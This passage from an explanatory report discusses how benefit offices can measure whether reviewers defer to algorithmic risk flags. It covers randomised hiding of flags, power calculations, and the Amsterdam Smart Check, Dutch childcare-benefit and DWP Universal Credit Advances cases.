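| All files | 900 of 2,000 (45%) | 6,800 of 8,000 (85%) |

The flag causes the entire 40-point gap in approval rates between the tiers, because without it the reviewers would have approved 77% of both. But the gap is zero among files with similar notes, so an analyst who compared those files would wrongly conclude that this office is World A and that its reviewers ignore the flag.

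The remedy is to adjust only for what was in the file before the flag appeared, just as Ben-Michael and colleagues adjust only for facts from before the judge saw the recommendation. An office would need to save a copy of each file just before the flag appears, because records keep changing. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) point out in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that in Allegheny County's child-protection data, the person named as the perpetrator could change between the tool's first run and a later analysis.

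An analyst who uses only early notes can still err in the other direction. Suppose applicants with high scores more often sound evasive on the phone, and nobody writes that down. The analyst will then attribute refusals to the flag when reviewers based them on the calls. Coston and colleagues call the assumption that the data contain everything relevant "untestable". They think it may be reasonable in child-welfare screening, where the data cover most of what call screeners use. It would be harder to justify in a benefit office that relies on phone calls and unrecorded conversations.

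### Hiding the flag at random

A safer approach is to change what reviewers see without changing the cases, or to find an occasion when this happened by accident. The table shows the results five such designs would produce in the two original worlds.

| Design | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the flag on random files | High-risk approvals stay at 45% | They rise to 77% |
| Put a false flag on low-risk files | Approvals stay at 85% | They fall to 45% |
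| Record a decision before the flag appears | First decisions are already 45% and 85% | First decisions are 77% in both tiers |
| Compare files just below and just above the threshold | Little or no difference | 85% below, 45% above |
| Use an accidental outage | High-risk approvals stay at 45% | They rise to 77% |

Hiding the score at random requires the fewest assumptions about the cases. In the Dane County study by Imai and colleagues, a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the judge received the score printout only when the number was even. Only the clerk knew which number came next, so prosecutors couldn't time a charge to get the score or avoid it. Staff calculated the score for every case, even when the judge didn't see it, which made it possible to sort the cases with hidden scores by tier.

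The weak point in comparing files with visible and hidden flags is the assumption that seeing a flag on one file doesn't affect decisions on others. A benefit reviewer might notice that the tool often flags large deposits and start to worry about deposits in every file. The flags would then also influence decisions on files where they were hidden, and the comparison would underestimate their effect.

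*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) models several versions of this problem. In one, a judge follows the tool only after it has appeared in more than, say, 60% of past cases. A trial that shows the score in half of all cases would find no effect, even though the judge would follow every recommendation if the court always used the tool. In another version, judges respond less to high-risk predictions as they see more of them, so a trial that shows only half of those predictions would exaggerate the effect of full use. Imai and colleagues tested for influence between cases and found none, but acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect it.

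Reviewers' responses to the flag may also change over months of use. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. If automation bias grows with exposure, reviewers who see the flag on half of their files will develop less of it than those who see it on all of them, and the trial will understate how much reviewers would eventually rely on the tool.

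One proposed design randomises reviewers instead of files. Some reviewers always see the flag, some never do, and others start or stop seeing it at staggered dates. Comparing long-time users with reviewers seeing the flag for the first time measures the effect of habit. Comparing reviewers who have just lost the flag with those who never had it shows whether using it has made them better or worse at working without it. With five time periods, the design needs at least ten reviewers, one for each schedule, and many more for a precise answer, so a small office could not run it.

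### When random hiding isn't possible

Researchers can instead put false flags on files, giving the same notes a high-risk mark for some reviewers and a low-risk mark for others. This removes the correlation between the notes and the risk mark, but doing it to real applicants would mean misleading the person who decides on their income. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider a randomised field trial of wrong scores ethically unfeasible in child protection. Researchers therefore use invented or closed cases, and must assume that reviewers treat them as they would live ones. They must also keep false flags rare and believable so that reviewers keep trusting the tool.

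Even a reviewer who gives flags exactly the weight they deserve will follow some false ones, so researchers need to compare the shift in the reviewer's judgment with the shift a genuine flag would justify.

Another option is to have reviewers record a provisional decision before the flag appears and a final one afterward. This records what the reviewer would have decided without the flag, and it works with live cases. It assumes that reviewers wouldn't have changed their minds on a second look anyway, which an office can check by giving some of them a second look without a flag. It also assumes that recording a first decision doesn't make reviewers less willing to change it. Because reviewers have already read the file when the flag appears, the design can't show whether an earlier flag would have made them read less of it.

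An office can also compare cases on either side of the threshold, as the Wikipedia study did, without running an experiment. In Leila's office, a sudden drop in approvals at a score of 0.60 would be an effect of the flag, as long as nobody can adjust scores to move cases across the threshold. The result applies only to cases near the threshold, and the flag's effect might be different for an application that scores 0.95.

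The comparison also assumes that nothing except the flag changes at the threshold. In Leila's office, flagged files also go to the enforcement team, so a drop in approvals could reflect stricter staff or a more thorough search. Similarly, in child protection, Allegheny County's supervisor rule takes effect at the same score as a "mandatory" label, so a jump at that score would combine the effects of the label and the rule.

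Accidental errors in scores can also help separate the effect of a flag from the effect of the case itself. In Allegheny County, a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores, which let De-Arteaga and colleagues compare decisions on cases with the same displayed score but different correct scores. The fault probably didn't affect cases at random, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Part of the fault was that database queries wrongly returned zero. This could change a score only when the true value wasn't zero, so families with more recorded history were more exposed to the fault.

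*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies a child-protection agency where, because of a display failure, the software could show the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Mornings and afternoons may differ for other reasons, so the researchers measure how the difference between them changed after the tool was introduced. Suppose that morning reviewers in a benefit office approved 70% of applications before the tool and 60% after it, while afternoon reviewers went from 72% to 70%. The morning approval rate fell by 10 percentage points and the afternoon rate by 2, so the estimated effect of the tool is a fall of 8 points.

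This estimate assumes that mornings and afternoons would have changed by the same amount without the tool. Haim and Vaithianathan could not fully check this because they lacked precise records of which earlier cases went to which session. After the tool arrived, the average risk score was the same in both sessions, but the cases differed in other ways, such as the share that came from medical staff (15% in the morning and 18% in the afternoon).

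Even in the mornings, staff did not have to look at the score. If they looked mainly when a case was difficult, comparing cases where they looked with cases where they didn't would mix the effect of the score with the difficulty of the case. Haim and Vaithianathan therefore base their main estimates on whether the score was available, not on whether staff looked at it. This makes the comparison fairer, but it measures the effect of offering the score, which will usually be smaller than the effect on staff who read it.

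## How many cases does a pilot need to tell the explanations apart?

Whichever design an office chooses, it needs enough cases to tell a real effect from chance. Suppose an office tests its tool on 40 applications, 20 high-risk and 20 low-risk, and shows reviewers the result on every file. They approve 9 of the high-risk cases (45%) and 17 of the low-risk ones (85%). The approval gap is 40 points, the same as in the office that decided 10,000 applications.

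With so few cases, the manager first has to rule out luck. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small tables, gives the probability (the p-value) of a split at least this uneven if the 26 approvals had been spread at random across the 40 files. Here the p-value is about 0.019, or 1 in 53. The test tends to give p-values that are too high, according to *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables*, so luck is probably an even poorer explanation than this figure suggests.

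The p-value can't distinguish reviewers who ignore the flag from reviewers who read only the flag, because either group could produce these counts.

### Splitting 40 cases by their notes

The manager then sorts the files by whether their notes are unfavourable or clean.

| | High-risk approved | Low-risk approved | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable notes | 6 of 16 (38%) | 1 of 3 (33%) | −4 points |
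| Clean notes | 3 of 4 (75%) | 16 of 17 (94%) | 19 points |
| All files | 9 of 20 (45%) | 17 of 20 (85%) | 40 points |

Most of the high-risk files have unfavourable notes and most of the low-risk files don't. To compare like with like, the manager can average the two gaps, weighting each by its number of files:

adjusted gap = (19 × −4.2 + 21 × 19.1) / 40 ≈ 8 points

The adjusted gap is 8 points, down from 40, but this is only weak evidence for World A because the 95% confidence interval runs from about −28 to +44 points. The notes could account for none of the original gap or for more than all of it. Qiu, Qian and colleagues (2024) examine a different weighting in *Clarifying the Role of the Mantel-Haenszel Risk Difference Estimator in Randomized Clinical Trials*. It favours groups where both tiers are well represented, and here it gives a gap of 9 points, with an interval from −27 to +44.

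The interval is so wide because the comparison depends on three low-risk files with unfavourable notes and four high-risk files with clean ones. The adjusted gap would have been −5 points if reviewers had approved the fourth clean high-risk file, and 21 points if they had refused one more. Either change would have moved the unadjusted gap by only 5 points.

Even this interval is probably too narrow. Schnuerch, Ocampo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Covariate-Adjusted Risk Differences in Small-Sample Clinical Trials*, simulated trials with 30 to 150 patients and found that several common methods, including the one Qiu and colleagues examine, understated the uncertainty in the smallest trials. The problem largely disappeared once trials had 120 patients.

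### How many cases are enough?

The office would do better to hide the flag on a random half of its high-risk files and compare approval rates. The number of files it needs depends on the size of the effect it wants to detect. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, recommend choosing the smallest difference that would matter in practice, which is a question for the people who run the service and not for a statistician. The office must also choose the test's power, which is the probability of detecting an effect of that size if it exists. The usual choices are 80% power and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of cases in each arm is then

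n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the approval rates with the flag hidden and shown, and p̄ is their average. For a fall from 80% to 60%, the formula gives (1.27 + 0.53)² / 0.2², or about 81.2, so the office needs 82 cases per arm. For a fall from 80% to 70%, it gives just over 293, so the office needs 294.

| Fall in high-risk approvals | Cases per arm | Both arms | Power with only 20 per arm |
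|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 40% | 23 | 46 | 75% |
| 80% to 60% | 82 | 164 | 28% |
| 80% to 70% | 294 | 588 | 11% |
| 80% to 75% | 1,094 | 2,188 | 7% |

An experiment with 20 files per arm would therefore miss a 20-point effect almost three-quarters of the time, and slightly more often with Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative. A child-protection trial in Douglas County, Colorado, was also underpowered. An office with 2,000 high-risk applications a year could collect 164 files in a month and 588 in three and a half months. It would need more than a year to collect enough to detect a 5-point effect.

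Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of cases a pilot needs. If staff can choose whether to look at the flag, and do so on only half of the files where it is available, a 20-point effect of seeing the flag becomes a 10-point effect of making it available. The office then needs 588 cases instead of 164.

An office that wants to know whether the flag widens the approval gap also needs low-risk cases, some with the risk result shown and some with it hidden. If the flag lowers the approval rate for high-risk cases from 80% to 70% and the low-risk rate stays at 85%, detecting the change in the gap takes about 490 cases in each of the four groups, or nearly 2,000 in all.

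The office should also allow for cases it will lose, such as applications that people withdraw. If it expects to lose 10%, it should divide the required number by 0.9, which turns 164 into 183. Losses can be much larger. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), which tested people's decisions with and without AI support, needed 340 participants. In one of its two studies, the researchers excluded 209 of the 551 people they recruited. Two-thirds of those who failed an attention check were in the group without AI support. Uneven losses like these can bias a comparison, and recruiting more people doesn't remove the bias.

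### When flags and notes go together

If the office can't hide the flag, it has to separate the effect of the flag from the effect of the notes statistically. This is harder the more closely the two are correlated, a problem statisticians call collinearity. *Sample Size Guidelines for Logistic Regression from Observational Studies with Large Population* describes a rule by Hsieh for adjusting the sample size:

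cases needed = cases needed without correlation / (1 − r²)

Here *r* is the note-risk correlation, about 0.65 in the 40-case pilot. The table applies the rule to the 164 and 588 cases above. The totals are rough because the original figures were for an experiment with two equal arms.

| Note-risk correlation | Multiplier | Cases for a 20-point effect | Cases for a 10-point effect |
|---|---|---|---|
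| 0 | 1.0 | 164 | 588 |
| 0.65 | 1.7 | 285 | 1,020 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 456 | 1,633 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 863 | 3,095 |

The multiplier rises because the analysis relies on mismatched files, which are high-risk cases with clean notes and low-risk cases with unfavourable ones. Seven of the pilot's 40 files were mismatched. If half of an office's files are high-risk and half have unfavourable notes, a correlation of 0.9 between the two leaves only 5% of files mismatched.

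Hiding the flag at random avoids this cost, because the multiplier is then about 1 however strong the note-risk correlation.

Leaving the notes out of the analysis would bring back the original 40-point gap, which mixes the effects of the notes and the flag, although it would also remove the multiplier. In *Regression with Highly Correlated Predictors*, Gregorich, Strohmaier and colleagues (2021) argue against dropping a variable merely because it is highly correlated with another.

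Collecting more cases doesn't help if the analyst codes the notes too crudely. Suppose reviewers ignore the flag and approve 60% of files with a minor problem and 20% of files with a serious one, but the analyst codes both kinds as "unfavourable". If three-quarters of the unfavourable high-risk files have a serious problem, but only a quarter of the unfavourable low-risk files do, reviewers will approve 30% of the high-risk group and 50% of the low-risk group. The analyst will see a 20-point gap between files with the same code, although the flag had no effect.

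With 93 of these files in each tier, the analyst would have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant gap, and more files would raise that chance. In simulations reported in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) likewise found that imperfect measurement of a control variable produced false positives, most often in large samples.

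### When only a few reviewers take part

The calculations so far treat every decision as independent, but some reviewers are stricter than others. ThinkAdvisor's *RAND analyst some SSDI examiners are easy graders* (2012) reports congressional testimony about examiners who decide US disability insurance claims. Their approval rates had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, even after adjustment for differences between their cases.

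Caseworkers in the main US food-benefit programme seem to differ much less. Cook and East (2023), in *The Effect of Means-Tested Transfers on Work*, studied one state where the phone system assigned applicants to caseworkers roughly at random. A caseworker one standard deviation more generous than average raised the chance of approval by 1 percentage point, from a base of 52%. Caseworkers had no discretion over the eligibility rules and software made the final decision, so they probably differed mainly in how much they helped people finish their applications. Differences between reviewers may therefore matter more in jobs that require more judgment.

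Suppose an office shows the flag to only two of its four reviewers, and its reviewers differ in strictness as much as the disability examiners. The difference in average strictness between the two pairs will then have a standard deviation of 6 points, so their approval rates could easily be up to 12 points apart even if the flag did nothing. More files per reviewer won't reduce that uncertainty, so this office couldn't reliably detect a 10-point effect.

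Statistical corrections can't do much with four reviewers either. Most of the usual methods perform poorly with few groups, as *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small* (2018) points out. There are only six ways to choose two reviewers out of four, so even if the flag had no effect, there would be a one-in-six chance that the two reviewers who see it have the lowest approval rates.

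Randomising within each reviewer solves most of this problem. Each reviewer sees the flag on a random half of their own high-risk files, so a strict reviewer lowers approvals equally in both arms. Vierron and Giraudeau (2009), in *Design effect in multicenter studies*, calculate how much such choices matter for medical trials that take place in several centres, and their reasoning carries over to reviewers. The design effect is the number by which researchers must multiply the sample size because of the grouping:

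- randomising within each reviewer: 1 − ρ
- assigning whole reviewers to one arm: about 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of cases per reviewer, and ρ is the share of the variation in decisions due to differences between reviewers. In a hypothetical study of ten centres with ρ at 0.10, Vierron and Giraudeau get a design effect of 0.91 when every centre has a similar mix of the two groups, and 4.28 when each centre belongs entirely to one group. They derived the formulas for continuous outcomes, so the numbers are approximate for approvals and refusals.

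For reviewers who differ by 6 points around an average approval rate of 70%, ρ is about 0.017. Randomising within reviewers reduces the required number of cases only from 164 to about 161, but it avoids the much larger loss from assigning whole reviewers. The analysis should still account for who decided each case. *Accounting for centre-effects in multicentre trials with a binary outcome* calculates that ignoring the grouping in a trial designed for 80% power would lower that power by only 0.4 percentage points at a ρ of 0.01, but by 12.1 points at 0.25.

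Four reviewers may still not represent the wider staff. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, explain that an analysis needs to allow for grouping when the groups studied are a sample from a larger population of groups. If the flag's effect varies between reviewers with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average among four of them estimates the average for all staff with a margin of error of about 10 points, however many files each one reads. An office that wants to know only about those four reviewers can ignore this part of the uncertainty.

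### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

Suppose the office hides the flag on a random half of 40 high-risk files, and the flag actually lowers approvals from 80% to 60%. With 20 files per arm, a difference of less than 25 points can't be significant at the 5% level under Fisher's test, so any significant fall in approvals will overstate the true 20-point effect. For example, if reviewers approve 16 of the 20 files with the flag hidden, the result is significant only if they approve 9 or fewer with it shown, a fall of at least 35 points.

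Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure (2026), in *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses*, measured this exaggeration by simulating trials that compared two averages. Among significant results, the average estimate was 1.13 times the true effect at 80% power, 1.41 times at 50%, 1.78 times at 30% and 2.12 times at 20%. The office's 40-file experiment has about 28% power, so a significant estimate would probably be nearly twice the true effect.

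Low power is common even in medicine. In *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020) analysed 23,747 results from clinical trials and estimated that the median power was 13%. They expect a result that is just significant at the 5% level to overstate the true effect by a factor of 1.7.

Chance and measurement error can push a weak effect past the significance threshold, even in a small study. For this reason, *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* describes it as a fallacy to conclude, as people sometimes do, that an effect must be strong because a small study detected it.

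Exaggerated estimates can also make the next study too small. If the office mistook the first pilot's 40-point gap for the effect of the flag, it would plan an experiment with 22 cases per arm. If the true effect were a fall from 80% to 60%, that experiment would have about 30% power. *A website for pilot and feasibility studies* lists planning the main study from a pilot's effect size as a common mistake. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) took a similar risk by fitting a statistical model to data from a 57-person pilot and using it to simulate larger studies. The simulations led to a target of 300 participants, which was too few if the pilot exaggerated the effects.

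### What a small pilot can report

A pilot of 40 cases can still show whether a larger experiment would work. *A tutorial on pilot studies* advises researchers to focus on feasibility and to treat a non-significant result from an underpowered study as inconclusive, not negative. In a benefit office, the pilot could check whether the software hides the flag, whether two people agree on which notes are unfavourable, and how long each review takes. Even if the software hid the flag correctly on all 40 files, its true failure rate could still be as high as 7%.

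The pilot also gives a rough estimate of the note-risk correlation. With 40 files and an observed value of 0.65, the true correlation probably lies between about 0.4 and 0.8. An office that couldn't hide the flag would therefore need between 1.2 and 2.8 times as many cases as the basic formula gives. Planning for the higher figure would be safest.

Small studies can also publish simple counts and state their limited statistical power. Rosbach and colleagues reported how often pathologists had switched from a right answer to a wrong one, without a significance test, because their filtered data no longer reliably met the assumptions of the planned tests. *It makes you think* (2025), a study of AI-assisted office work with 12 people in each of two groups, reported only 47% power to detect an effect that psychologists conventionally call large. It would have needed about 26 people per group to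 reach 80%.

The office should decide before the pilot what results would justify going ahead, such as the flag staying hidden on at least 38 of 40 files. According to *A tutorial on pilot studies*, it can later combine the pilot's data with the main study's if both draw on the same pool of cases and use the same methods. The invented pilot showed the flag on every file, so its cases couldn't count toward an experiment that hides the flag at random. If the office had hidden the flag at random from the start, the pilot's 20 high-risk cases would have counted toward the 164 it needed.

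## What have benefit offices' own pilots and systems shown?

Amsterdam once had nearly enough cases for an experiment like that. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city ran its Smart Check tool on almost 1,600 live applications for income support in 2023. Staff checked each flag before anything happened to the applicant. But the city wanted to know whether the model was accurate and fair, not whether staff trusted it too much, so any evidence about reviewers has to come from figures collected for another purpose.

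### A model trained on investigators' verdicts

Before Smart Check, a caseworker read each application and sent suspicious ones to the enforcement team. This process picked out about 7% of cases, according to Lighthouse Reports. The team found nothing wrong in more than half of the applications it investigated. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's initial review. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and reject a higher share of those it investigated, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

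Smart Check is an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that calculates a contribution from each feature and, roughly speaking, adds them up, so staff can see which facts raised a score. The model used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of past addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided stand-ins for them such as postcodes.

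The developers trained Amsterdam's model on about 3,400 past investigations, which city staff had labeled according to whether the case had been worth investigating. The city admitted that these labels were open to subjective interpretation. The model therefore learned to predict what the city's investigators tended to conclude, including their mistakes. Because it had learned the department's habits, reviewers in the same department would reach the same conclusion as the model in some cases even if they never saw its flags.

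The city flagged applications that scored above 0.56, which is easy to misread as a 56% chance of a problem. More than half of the training cases had the label "investigation-worthy", compared with the 7% that caseworkers picked out in ordinary work. Suppose the two groups differed only in how common such cases were, at 50% and 7%. The corrected odds at the threshold are then

0.56/0.44 × (7/93) / (50/50) ≈ 0.096

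or a chance of about 9%. The correction is rough, because caseworkers may have missed some cases that deserved an investigation and picked out others that didn't. Still, a reviewer who took the raw score literally would have been far too suspicious. The Algorithm Register describes a label, "research-worthy" or "not research-worthy", with an explanation of the data behind it, so staff may never have seen the number.

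### Checking flags with nothing at stake

The city first tried the model on applications received between April 2021 and March 2022. Investigators then reviewed the flagged applications again, with no consequences for the applicants, and decided which flags were right.

By that measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

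The city counted wrong flags as a share of everyone in a group because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. A reviewer deciding how far to trust a flag needs to know the share of flags that are wrong instead. Lighthouse Reports gives both figures for the original model, and the two measures rank the groups in opposite orders.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
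|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The tool was more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch applicants, but a larger share of its flags on non-Dutch applicants were correct. A reviewer who discounted those flags after hearing that the tool was biased against foreigners would have been discounting the more reliable ones.

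The city tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training data. Among the cases labelled as worth investigating, it gave people with a non-Western nationality less weight and people with a Western nationality more. It did the reverse among the other cases. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared, and internal tests suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

Automation bias may have made the model look better in this test, because the investigators apparently reviewed only flagged applications. Anyone who knew how the city had chosen the applications also knew that the model had flagged all of them. Suppose that 40 out of 100 flags are right. Careful investigators would confirm those 40, but investigators who also accepted a quarter of the 60 wrong flags would confirm 55, which would make the same tool look much more accurate. The city could have guarded against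 this by mixing in unflagged applications and not telling the investigators which were which.

### The live pilot

In the live pilot, a flagged application went through the same three human stages as Leila's. The city had hoped Smart Check would reduce the number of investigations, but Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly increased them and was hardly any better than the old process at finding applications that deserved investigation.

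The bias also changed direction. The reweighted model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others. Lighthouse Reports also found more wrong flags among applicants with children, a group the city said it had not examined.

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, which is consistent with the mismatch between the training data and ordinary applications. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but a low threshold wouldn't explain why the bias had moved to new groups. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. But the city could not say for certain that the tool didn't discriminate, and in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot.

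A page on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives a more favourable account. It reports that in the final evaluation the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. This conflicts with Lighthouse Reports' account, because more flags with about the same hit rate would produce more false positives. Lighthouse Reports' account deserves more weight, since the city ran the journalists' tests on its own pilot data and gave them the totals. Some doubt remains, though, because the city couldn't fully reproduce its earlier results when it reran parts of its analysis for the journalists.

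The sources also disagree about when the pilot ran and when the city ended the project. The Algorithm Register dates the pilot from April to July 2023, openresearch.amsterdam from April to August, and Lighthouse Reports from June to August. The Pulitzer Center gives March as the planned start. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city council voted in April, evidently of 2024, to stop the project, but Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the city shelved it that autumn.

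### Did staff judge the same cases in parallel?

The disagreement about dates matters mainly because it is tied to a disagreement about how the pilot was run. According to the Pulitzer Center, the pilot began with a limited set of applicants, and a human reviewed each application at the same time as the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model scored all incoming applications and fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two.

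The city has a record of unaided decisions, which most offices lack, only if caseworkers judged the applications without seeing the model's label.

Two explanations could reconcile the accounts. The "human review" might be the enforcement employee's check, which, according to the Algorithm Register, takes place after the model has assigned the label. Or the city might have started in the spring with a small group of applications that staff also judged separately, then switched to the model alone in June. This would also explain the dates, but no source describes the pilot that way.

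The Smart Check pilot may have been just large enough for a simple test of the flag's effect. Reliably detecting a fall in approvals from 80% to 60% takes 164 high-risk files, with the flag hidden on half of them. If 1,600 applications were flagged at the caseworkers' rate of 7%, there would be only 112 such files. Smart Check flagged more than that, and it would have reached 164 by flagging just over 10%. Detecting a 10-point effect takes 588 flagged files, so the pilot was too small for that unless Smart Check flagged more than a third of all applications.

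### Did the reviewers know about the flag?

Enforcement staff could almost certainly see the model's label. They received an application because the model had labelled it, and the city trained them to use the model's information. The city also wrote work instructions to stop them from trusting the result too much, and the Algorithm Register lists automation bias as the reason. Those instructions would have had little purpose if staff couldn't see the label.

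The official who made the final decision may have known less. An application that came with an enforcement colleague's opinion had attracted suspicion, but it had not necessarily been flagged, because income-support staff could also refer unflagged applications. The official might therefore have responded more to the colleague's opinion than to the flag.

In a letter to its council drafted in 2024, the City of Amsterdam describes a further safeguard: a second person always checks the decision on a benefit application. This can catch careless mistakes, but it is weaker against automation bias because the second person reads the same file and may know about the same flag. Suppose each person would wrongly accept a bad flag 30% of the time. Both would accept it 9% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but the rate could be close to 30% if they tended to accept bad flags for the same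 reasons.

The pilot cannot show how large the problem of automation bias was or whether the instructions and training worked. Measuring their effect would require a comparison with staff who did not receive them, or at least a record of how the same staff had treated flags beforehand. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city and opposed the project, acknowledged that the city had taken automation bias into account along with everything else on the responsible-AI checklist.

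It seems clear that Amsterdam's reviewers did not accept every flag, because the flags counted as wrong in the results are those that city staff judged to be wrong. If the hit rate was close to that of the old process, in which more than half of investigations found nothing, staff may have eventually rejected around half of the flags. The public accounts do not separate flags that the first reviewer dismissed from those that an investigator cleared later. The difference matters to applicants, because a first reviewer who dismisses a flag spares them the investigation.

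A high rejection rate is also compatible with some automation bias. Reviewers who rejected 50% of the flags might have found no reason for concern in 60% of the same files if they had read them without flags. The rejection rate also doesn't measure omission errors on unflagged applications. For those, it would be more useful to compare how often income-support staff referred unflagged applications to the enforcement team during the pilot with how often they had referred similar ones before it.

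### Who produced the new bias?

When the pilot found that women were 22% more likely than men to get a wrong flag, the city and the journalists treated this as a fault in the model. It may have been. But a wrong flag takes two steps, since the model has to flag the application and a person then has to decide that the flag was wrong:

wrong flags as a share of applicants = share flagged × share of those flags that staff reject

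A difference between men and women could come from either step. Each of the two invented offices below receives 800 applications from women and 800 from men.

| | Women flagged | Flags on women rejected | Men flagged | Flags on men rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased model | 244 | 122 (50%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| Biased reviewers | 200 | 122 (61%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |

Both offices report 22% more wrong flags on women. In the first, the model flags women too readily. In the second, the model flags men and women equally often, but reviewers clear women more readily. If the flags on women and men were equally accurate, these reviewers would be favouring women, even though the office's statistics would make it look as if women were treated unfairly.

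Some evidence from Amsterdam supports the second possibility. The old process, which had no model, also produced more wrong flags on women and on Dutch nationals. In both processes, investigators decided which flags were wrong, so if they cleared women and Dutch nationals more readily, both would show this pattern. The consequence-free test is evidence against this explanation, because city investigators judged those flags too and found more wrong ones among men and people without Dutch citizenship. But that test used the model before reweighting, older applications, and verdicts that affected nobody, and any of these differences might explain the reversal.

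This explanation is only a hypothesis, and a biased model is at least as plausible. The city could have tested the hypothesis by giving staff a mix of flagged and unflagged files with the labels removed.

### The childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to choose which childcare-benefit claims to examine for fraud. Amnesty International (2023) says the algorithm was discriminatory and helped cause the scandal that followed. The Pulitzer Center reports that officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the affair in 2021.

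According to an earlier Amnesty report, *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model sent high-scoring applications to an official for manual review, but the official got no information about why the score was high. This made the flag very hard to weigh properly. An official who noticed that a parent had a low income could not tell whether the model had already counted it, and so could easily count it twice. The official also could not see whether the score was based on something that should not have counted at all, such as the parent's nationality.

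The officials could ask parents for more evidence, stop payments or reclaim them. A Dutch parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that the tax authority had followed an all-or-nothing approach, under which a family could lose its benefit for the entire year over a small fault in the paperwork. Once a flag had started the search for faults, an official who applied that rule could ruin a family without believing anything false about it.

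It is much less clear what the officials did because of the score. The 35,000 accusations are not a count of cases in which a reviewer deferred to the model, because the authority also pursued whole groups of parents when it suspected their childminding agency, which required no risk score. The scandal shows how much harm a flag can do when the people it selects face strict rules, but it doesn't provide an estimate of automation bias. It may also have made Dutch officials warier of algorithms, which could have affected the survey experiments that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran with them.

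### A flag that British staff don't see

Universal Credit is the UK's main working-age benefit, and new claimants who can't wait for their first payment can get a loan called an advance. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used its Universal Credit Advances model since around 2022 to give each claimant a risk score and flag those above a threshold for staff to review, according to Counsel, a magazine for barristers.

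DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* states that the staff who review these requests receive no risk rating and aren't told that the model produced the referral. The department also mixes the high-risk requests with others from a control group, so a reviewer can't assume that the model flagged every request in the queue as high-risk.

A reviewer can refuse the advance, but the claimant can still ask for another, and the refusal doesn't automatically end the Universal Credit claim, which the department decides separately. This separation limits the effect of a mistaken suspicion, though a claimant who is wrongly refused may still go without money they need that week.

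Reviewers rejected about 7,000 high-risk requests over three years, which directly saved less than £5 million, according to figures from DWP's top official in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. That is around 2,300 rejections a year, compared with the 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, that DWP provided in 2024–25. The rejection rate can't be calculated without the number of requests the model flagged. It would be 70% if the model flagged 10,000 requests, but only 10% if it flagged 70,000.

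Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud* reports that the model is three times as effective as manual sampling at identifying high-risk claims. If that figure comes from comparing the two groups in the mixed queue, it is more trustworthy than the result of Amsterdam's early test, because reviewers who don't know which requests the model flagged can't favour its choices.

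The mixed queue also offers a rare chance to measure the approval gap when reviewers can't see the flag. Suppose they approve 95% of control requests and 85% of high-risk ones. If nothing else in the file reveals which requests are high-risk, the whole 10-point gap must come from differences between the requests.

Hiding the flag also withholds some information from reviewers. If the queue is split evenly between the two groups and the rejections in these invented rates are correct, a reviewer who knows only that a request is in the queue should estimate a 10% chance that it should be rejected. Knowing the group would change that estimate to 5% or 15%. The loss of information is modest for a reviewer who is going to examine the request anyway.

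The queue itself can still act as a flag, because staff may examine a referred request more suspiciously than an ordinary one, however it was referred. This would make them stricter with both groups, so comparing the two would not reveal the effect. DWP could look for it by comparing its control requests with similar ones that never entered the queue, if staff decide those too.

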